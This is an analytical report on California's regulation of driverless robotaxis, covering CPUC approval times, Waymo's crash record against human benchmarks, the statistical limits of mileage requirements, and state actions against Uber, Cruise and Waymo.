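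### California's approval times

Waymo's first application to the CPUC for paid driverless service took 241 days. Its next two applications, to widen the service, went much faster, but the fourth took longer again.

| What Waymo asked for | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from DMV to CPUC approval | Days from filing to CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless service in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Permit already held | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | – | 241 |
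| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula and San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California; the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 266 | 198 |

These dates come from the CPUC's approval letter of August 2026. Waymo's filing gives 1 May 2025 for the third approval, which would make the wait 45 days instead of 63.

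The last widening took 203 days longer than the one before it. Waymo added 59 of those days by filing 68 days after the DMV's approval, compared with nine days in 2025. It had to revise its Passenger Safety Plan to cover a new vehicle as well as new areas, which may explain the later filing.

The CPUC's review accounted for the other 144 days. The two protests from San Diego took up less than a month, since Waymo had answered them by 24 February. Staff then waited until 1 May to ask about unaccompanied children and disruptions. Waymo replied in two weeks, and the second round of comments closed on 28 May. Approval took another 78 days.

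In its letter, the CPUC doesn't explain the two long gaps. Staff may have been more careful because of the size of the expansion, or because of the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, which stopped Waymo's cars at junctions. The CPUC leaves the review of how the cars drive to the DMV, so that review doesn't account for the extra time.

### The approved area and the area served

In November 2025, the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Before that, Waymo's permit in Southern California mostly stopped at the Los Angeles city limits. The company gave no timetable for most of the new territory.

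Waymo has used only a small part of the area it is approved to serve. On 1 September 2026 it served about 500 square miles in California, including 50 in San Diego. Sacramento had both state approvals by mid-August but was still not among the 15 cities Waymo served in November.

The DMV therefore makes one decision about a very large area, and Waymo makes many smaller ones within it. The extension to La Jolla needed no new state approval because the permit already covered San Diego. This saves the state from reviewing each small expansion, and so far Waymo has expanded much more slowly than its permit allows. But the DMV approved San Diego nine months before the first public ride there, so it could have considered evidence from Waymo's driverless testing in between only by reopening its decision.

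### How California's pace compares

The time between removing the safety driver and opening driverless rides to the public has fallen sharply.

| City | Driverless operation begins | Public driverless service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | March 2022 | August 2023 (CPUC approves paid rides) | 17 months |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | From November 2025 | February 2026 | About 3 months |
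| Denver, San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| Las Vegas | July 2026 | 14 September 2026 | About 10 weeks |

San Francisco was slow partly because of the CPUC's 241-day review and partly because Waymo was still proving its fifth-generation system in a dense city. Waymo began carrying public riders there with a safety driver in August 2021, after rides for employees earlier that year (Waymo, 2021). Phoenix took even longer with far less regulation. More than three years passed between its first public riders and its first public driverless rides. Early launches were slow everywhere, so state approvals can't explain the whole difference.

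Waymo could grow quickly once its technology was more mature, as it did in Austin. It opened there with Uber in the year before November 2025, when Texas required no state authorization. By September 2026 it served 150 square miles, more than in Los Angeles, and it had added freeways by November. The four cities that opened in February 2026 were in Texas and Florida. *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities* (Korosec, 2026) describes the same gradual invitations there as in earlier launches.

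San Diego is the most useful comparison because it opened on the same day as Denver and Tampa. California's review took 266 days, but Waymo spent much of that time preparing, and employees were riding without a safety driver five weeks before the CPUC's approval. In November 2025, Waymo expected to open to San Diego riders in mid-2026. The review may have delayed that opening by a few weeks, since public rides began only 18 days after approval. The delay probably mattered more for the Ojai in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo already had a large service.

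Regulators can still delay a launch when the company considers itself ready. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026 but had no permit by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026).

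## What the driving record shows

On city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places, and outside researchers have reached the same conclusion. This record is less helpful for deciding on the next permit, because it covers few of the roads a company wants to add and leaves out failures that don't end in a crash.

### Waymo and human drivers

The largest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself, which counts 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone over the same distance in the same areas, while its own cars had about three. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who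 was at fault.

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by car insurers. The researchers started with the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. They then read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo.

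Those 64 crashes happened in 50 million miles of driving, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles across 222 billion miles.

The table shows both sets of results, with 95% intervals, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, in brackets. The intervals for Waymo's own figures are approximate, calculated from its rounded crash counts.

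| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes a person would report to police | – | 68% fewer (60–75%) |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer (79–85%) | 81% fewer (68–89%) |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 82% fewer (77–85%) | – |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer (85–99%) | – |

A third comparison, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The study is older and smaller than the other two, but unlike them it partly reflects who was at fault, because it counts liability claims.

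All of this evidence is about Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage.

### Which crashes became rarer

Waymo's improvement varies a lot by type of crash. This table covers crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
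| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. If Waymo's cars braked so abruptly that people kept running into them, they should have been hit much more often than human-driven cars.

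Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reached a similar result without using mileage. He used a language model to sort every company's federal crash reports by type, then compared the mix with a national sample of human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes than of the human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human drivers did each equally often. This method can include companies that keep their mileage secret, but it can't show whether their vehicles crash more or less often than people do. The results also mostly reflect Waymo, which accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample.

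### How to build a human benchmark

The human side of the comparison is harder to get right than the Waymo side, for several reasons.

**What counts as a crash.** Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. People rarely call the police about such minor collisions, so simply counting reports would make Waymo look much worse than it is. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are easier to identify in both its own reports and police records. Teoh and colleagues instead judged each crash individually.

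About a third of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag or serious injury figures, so those comparisons probably understate its reductions slightly.

US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's fleet gets one crash on its record each time one of its cars collides with someone else's, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate would make a fleet that drives like everyone else look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

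Both comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo also weights the human crash rate toward the parts of a city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

The benchmark for San Francisco depends heavily on which streets it covers. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is about 1.3. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to 1.9. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap, because Teoh and colleagues used a large urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the districts it serves.

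Waymo's approach seems better in principle, because a taxi that spends its day downtown should be compared with human drivers downtown. But it also leaves more room for modelling choices. Against the lower benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be around 64% instead of 90%. This suggests that the cars are clearly safer than human drivers there, but that the percentages are only rough.

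### The main criticisms

**Waymo assesses its own safety record.** It publishes its mileage and the identification number of every crash it counts, so others can repeat the analysis, and it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals. Teoh and colleagues built their own benchmark for human drivers, but they relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and two of them had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees.

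They also depended on companies' own descriptions of crashes, and Jang gives a reason to be careful with those. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. The language model, given only the written descriptions, identified seven of them. A human reader might do better, but would be reading the same text. Jang's own rear-end result uses the points of contact, so it does not have this problem.

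It is similarly unclear which crashes were serious enough to report. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report. Their percentages imply that roughly 180 of the 736 reports show such signs, slightly more than the 159 they kept. If they undercounted Waymo's crashes by the same proportion, the overall reduction would be about 64% instead of 68%.

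**Empty cars lower the injury rate because they have no passengers to injure.** About half of the driverless Waymos in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone, but they don't explain why there are fewer crashes. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

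**The average driver is a low standard for comparison.** The human figures include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many of them drive old cars. Waymo responds that these are the drivers actually on the road, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The insurance study addressed the objection about old cars by also comparing Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. There is no equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

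**The average mixes old and new software.** Waymo combines all its driverless miles since it began. This problem is less serious because the fleet has grown so quickly that most of the miles are recent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles in its four older markets. By June 2026 the total in those markets had reached 263 million, so the cars drove more than a third of those miles in six months. A recent change for the worse would therefore affect the average fairly soon, though a fault in last week's update would not show up yet.

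Some differences remain uncorrected. Waymo adjusts for place but not for time of day, because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. None of the five cities gets much snow.

### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much more limited, because fatal crashes are rare even for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's vehicles were in none, but average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

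Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes rises to about six. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, saying it has not yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference. But its serious-injury category includes deaths and contains only about three crashes, so there have been at most three fatal ones, unless there were others for which Waymo couldn't get the police report. Three fatal crashes where six were expected could easily be luck. The difference would be statistically clear only if there had been no more than one.

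Even a complete count would need careful reading. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. A comparison that ignores fault would count this death against Waymo, just as it counts similar cases against human drivers. That is fair over thousands of crashes, but one such case can change the result when there are only a handful.

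Waymo has also used simulation to estimate its effect on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructing crashes caused by human mistakes can't show whether the system would make fatal mistakes that a human wouldn't.

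It is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars have far fewer fatal or serious-injury crashes on city streets. They probably cause fewer deaths too, since the crashes that most often kill people have become rarer, but no one can yet say how many fewer.

### What 50,000 miles can show

Waymo needed tens of millions of miles to establish these results, while California requires a robotaxi company to drive 50,000 before each driverless stage. If a company completes the first 50,000 without a crash, how much does that reveal about its system?

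If crashes happen at random at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

For 50,000 miles, 3/n is one crash per 16,700 miles. A clean record makes any higher rate unlikely, but every lower rate remains possible. The same calculation for other distances gives:

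| Miles without an event | What they rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (low-speed vehicles) | More than one event per 3,300 miles |
| 25,000 (widening a robotaxi permit) | More than one per 8,300 miles |
| 50,000 (each robotaxi stage) | More than one per 16,700 miles |
| 500,000 (each truck stage) | More than one per 167,000 miles |

The average US vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash therefore rules out only systems that crash at least about 18 times as often as people do. A system that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have about a one in five chance of completing those miles without a crash. Its chance would be more than two in five over the 25,000 miles that California requires to widen a permit.

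The California requirement provides no useful evidence about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. To show with the same confidence that its death rate was below the 2022 US rate, a company would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death, almost 4,500 times the California requirement.

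The real test is weaker still in that a safety driver is there to prevent crashes during the first 50,000 miles, so a clean record partly shows that the driver was paying attention. California also doesn't require those miles to be free of crashes, but asks the company to report what happened and leaves the DMV to judge.

These distances are long enough to reveal frequent problems. A system that fails once every 5,000 miles would fail about ten times in 50,000 miles on average, and the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in 20,000. If the company reports its failures honestly, the DMV will learn about a car that regularly freezes at junctions or loses track of its lane. The mileage requirement can therefore screen out systems that are plainly not ready, but it can't distinguish a system that is safer than a human driver from one that is several times more dangerous.

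### How an average hides a new kind of road

Crash rates have another weakness that more miles don't fix. When a company adds a new kind of road, the first miles there are a tiny part of its total, so even very poor performance barely changes its average crash rate.

Here is an example with invented figures. A fleet drives 10 million miles, 98% of them on city streets and 2% on freeways. It fails once per 100,000 miles on city streets and ten times as often on freeways.

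| | Miles | Failures | Failures at the city rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 9,800,000 | 98 | 98 |
| Freeways | 200,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 118 | 100 |

The overall rate rises by only 18%, which could easily be mistaken for chance, since a count that averages 100 will often land between 80 and 120. If the company also improved its city driving by 20%, the total would fall to about 98, and the fleet would seem slightly safer even though it had begun to fail on freeways.

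Looking at freeways separately makes the problem obvious, because 20 failures where two were expected is very unlikely to be chance. But this only works with enough freeway miles. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too little on them for a statistical result. The IIHS researchers left them out because Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways in the years they studied. No published comparison therefore covers the type of road that California closed to Waymo in November 2026.

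Small samples can also make a service look more dangerous than it is. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The two studies measure different things, but anyone who judged the Austin service on the first result would probably have been wrong.

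California requires 25,000 miles of driving to widen a permit but sets no minimum for the new part of the ODD, so its requirement has both problems. If a company were adding freeways and drove 2% of those miles on them, it would have driven only 500 freeway miles. Driving 500 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above one per 167 miles.

The same thing happens within a road type. Most freeway miles involve no roadworks, so a separate freeway crash rate could look good even if the cars handled lane closures badly. Dividing the data further, into freeways at night, freeways in rain and so on, leaves fewer miles to judge each condition by. For rare conditions, tests on a closed course or in simulation will usually provide evidence sooner than waiting for the fleet to encounter them.

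Waymo's injury crash rate in Atlanta and Austin is close to its rate in Phoenix and San Francisco, where it had already driven for years. A good record on city streets in one place seems to be decent evidence about crashes on city streets in another, though it is much weaker evidence about crashes on a new kind of road.

### What crash counts leave out

A low crash rate can miss unsafe driving, as it did in Atlanta and Austin. Of the five cities in Waymo's analysis, these two have the largest reductions in airbag crashes, at about 90% or more, and neither has had a crash with a serious injury. Yet in both cities, investigators documented Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out.

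Waymo issued a software recall for this in December 2025 and reported no collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it was fully in place. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

Drivers must not pass a stopped school bus because a child may be crossing, but usually none is, so most violations hurt nobody. Counting violations can therefore reveal the problem long before a child is hurt and it shows up in a crash count. Waymo told Paoletto that there were no injuries or collisions when its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, so a crash database would also have no record of that event.

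Other harms don't involve the car directly. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance, the patient may be worse off, but no one will record a crash. If a driver swerves around the robotaxi and hits someone else, Waymo's comparison leaves out the crash unless something touched the Waymo. This is reasonable because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that nobody touched, but it means that neither side of the comparison covers harm a vehicle causes without contact. This gap may matter more for a robotaxi, which can stop in the road and stay there, than for a human driver, who will normally move when asked.

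Miles are also the wrong denominator for many of these failures. A fleet could halve its school bus violations per mile just by driving more at night, when there are no school buses about. A better measure is the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed, out of all those they encountered. For construction zones, it would be entries per closure encountered. A company could estimate these numbers from its sensor data, although it would have to find the cases in which the car failed to recognise the bus or the closure. Neither California's reporting rules nor the federal ones require these numbers.

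Better crash data would still help. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage every month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising. They also want crash reports to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results show these cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, and their result for 2024 came out in the middle of 2026. By then Waymo had driven more than five times as far and had begun to carry the public on freeways.

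## How authority is restricted, suspended and restored

California can withdraw a company's permission completely or in part. The DMV's revised rules of April 2026 made the partial option much clearer by setting out how it can withdraw permission for one type of road, one area or some of the fleet. Arizona used such powers after a death in 2018, and California used them to suspend Cruise in 2023 and to ban Waymo from freeways in 2026. In each case, the state acted within about three weeks of the incident that prompted it, but had known little beforehand about the weaknesses behind that incident.

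### California's powers

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* provides for restrictions, suspensions and revocations. A suspension stops operation until the company has dealt with the problem, and a revocation takes the permit away. A restriction can:

- cut the number of vehicles in an area
- narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for example by area, road type or weather
- shorten the hours of operation
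- put a safety driver or other staff back in the vehicle

Speed is not on this list, but the list is open-ended and speed is part of the operational design domain (ODD). The DMV can act immediately or after giving notice, depending on its grounds.

| | With notice | Immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Unreasonable risk, misleading information, lapsed insurance, no answer to a request for information | Imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information, undisclosed autonomous functions, an open federal recall of the driving system |
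| Takes effect | After 30 days' written notice | At once |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, if the company wants it before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| When the hearing takes place | Before the order takes effect, if the request was in time | Within 21 days of the request, while the order stays in force |

A suspension over a recall can cover only the recalled vehicles. The company first appeals to the DMV, which issued the order, and the DMV's director or one of its officers conducts the hearing. After an immediate suspension, the company has to show why the suspension should not continue, which makes sense because the company has most of the data.

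Between quarterly reports, the DMV can demand information about an incident after a credible report from another agency, from the public or on a public website, and it can set a short deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. The company must send the DMV any police notice of noncompliance within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it as urgent.

Emergency officials can restrict vehicles fastest, by sending a company an electronic message that closes an area to its fleet for as long as they specify. The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes, but the vehicles may take longer to leave. If vehicles violate the order, the company may face permit restrictions or suspension, according to a DMV statement in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials need to arrange this in advance, because a company has 30 business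 days to give them the information required to send these messages.

Baker explained that if the DMV suspends or revokes a permit, the company automatically loses its CPUC authority to carry passengers in the same vehicles. He did not say that restricting a permit has the same effect, and Waymo has continued to carry passengers on city streets since the freeway ban.

### Uber in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving test cars on San Francisco's streets without a testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person was monitoring each car. The California DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then moved its cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed the company.

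On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.
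2. With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops.
3. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Vasquez took the wheel just before the impact and braked after it.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Some months before the crash, it had cut the staff in each car from two people to one. This made the safety driver the last safeguard, and the NTSB found that Uber did too little to check that its drivers were paying attention. The agency named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

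Uber stopped its tests in every city the next day. On 26 March, Ducey wrote to Uber suspending its permission to test on Arizona's roads. Uber closed its Arizona test programme in May and in 2020 agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Arizona had introduced its written statement for driverless operation less than three weeks before the crash, but it didn't apply to cars with a safety driver. It probably wouldn't have helped even if it had applied, because it covered matters such as traffic law and insurance, not how a company keeps its safety drivers attentive or which braking systems it has turned off. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing inattentive safety drivers, and have experts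 review the application before testing begins.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, warned executives by email that the test cars were routinely having accidents that caused damage. Arizona had no regular reporting that might have revealed this.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The CPUC allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to expand paid service in August 2023. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. The request had the same effect as a formal restriction, although the DMV did not set out its power to impose restrictions in detail until almost three years later.

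On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its system then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Moving out of traffic after a collision is usually the safer choice, and California asks companies to explain how their vehicles will do it. The manoeuvre was dangerous here because the system had misunderstood the collision. Someone reading a description of the safety feature would not have found this problem unless they had thought to ask what the car would do with a person underneath it.

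Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024. It found that Cruise's staff had intended to play the full video and rely on it to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented regulators from seeing it clearly or in full. Staff did not describe the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it before the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

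The bad connection may explain the missing part of the video, but not why nobody mentioned the most serious fact about the crash. A regulator that relies on companies for information needs them to volunteer important facts, because it may not know what to ask.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. The CPUC suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers the same day, and Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision.

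The penalties for what Cruise had failed to disclose came later:

| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, for a false report to a federal investigation |

These amounts were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars, and losing the permits mattered far more. Cruise resumed some driving with people at the wheel in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and in 2026 the California Assembly Transportation Committee described it as the one company to have lost both. The suspension was only one reason for the closure, but it left Cruise with no driverless service in its main market while Waymo grew.

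### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. The company paused its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributed this to the cars not knowing how to drive without working signals. Waymo's own explanation was different. It said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the assistants fell behind.

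If Waymo was right, the weakness was in the remote operation as much as in the cars. A team of assistants can seem large enough for years while cars need help at different times, then prove too small when something affects the whole city. A test with a few cars would not reveal this. The DMV's new immobilization reports would also omit stops that ended once an assistant replied.

The DMV and the CPUC both said they were looking into what had happened, and the DMV discussed emergency response with Waymo and other companies. Neither agency took away any of Waymo's authority. The outage probably prompted CPUC staff's questions about rider safety in May 2026. Waymo answered them in a supplement listed by Huneycutt (2026), who signed the approval of Waymo's expansion. For traffic, it would have been more useful to ask how many requests the assistants can handle at once and what the cars do when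 they have to wait.

### Waymo's freeway driving

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 16 times in 2026, on only four days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Cars do the same in Phoenix five more times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area |
| By 22 May | Waymo halts freeway rides |
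| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 29 July | Freeway rides have begun to return |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo has paused driverless freeway rides nationally |

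In April, Waymo's cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, the day after the second group of incidents, but the company kept its freeway service running for another month.

Waymo may have thought the problem was limited to certain closures in Phoenix. The California DMV had no routine way to judge this for itself. The regular reports it receives don't cover events in other states, and neither they nor the federal crash reports cover a car that enters a closure without hitting anything. The DMV does receive a copy of any federal defect report on the day a company files it, but Waymo didn't file one until June.

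After the Bay Area incidents, Waymo stopped freeway rides there and in Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended all service in four other cities a day earlier because of extreme weather and flooding. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduced a post by a passenger who said their car had driven through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police.

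Waymo told Quartz (2026) that the freeway halt was voluntary. The DMV later referred to "prior restrictions" after the May incidents, so the agency may have played some part in the halt.

NHTSA (2026) confirmed that the recall covered 3,871 units of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The Washington Times (2026) reported two causes from the federal filing: the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is harder to fix with better detection, because a car may detect the cones and still rate driving between them as the safer option.

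Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The update was meant to help the cars avoid construction zones and recognise when they were already in one. Waymo also added new operating procedures. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the company began returning to the freeways six weeks later.

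In November, 99 days after the cars returned, three of them entered the US 101 closure. Waymo says nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. The next day, officers in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter described footage of an officer swerving in front of a Waymo that tried to get past.

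This second incident suggests that the problem extends beyond cones and signs. Workers and police can temporarily change the rules of a road, and a car has to recognise this from signals that aren't on its map. A repair limited to construction zones could leave the same weakness elsewhere.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing after concluding that its driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that rides can continue on surface streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, but that some will take longer. Waymo is still testing on freeways with people behind the wheel.

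The national pause affected all five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides. By early December, there were no reports that the restriction had ended, and the DMV had given no timetable.

Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and pointed to its low rate of serious crashes. But that rate comes from city streets, and failures in a rare situation can have little effect on an average over millions of miles. The main argument for the ban is that Waymo's judgement looked unreliable. It had diagnosed the problem, updated its software and judged the cars ready to return, but they then entered another closure. The people at risk were workers on foot beside fast traffic.

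Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly between July and November. The DMV could reasonably act without this number because a mistake could kill someone, but it needs the number to decide whether the next repair has worked.

### How quickly and how far the states acted

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident that led to state action | 18 March 2018 | 2 October 2023 | 5 November 2026 |
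| State's order | 26 March 2018 | 24 October 2023 | 11 November 2026 |
| Days between them | 8 | 22 | 6 |
| What the company lost | All testing in Arizona | Driverless testing and deployment in California | Driverless freeway driving in California |
| What it kept | Nothing in Arizona | Testing with safety drivers | City service and testing with safety drivers |

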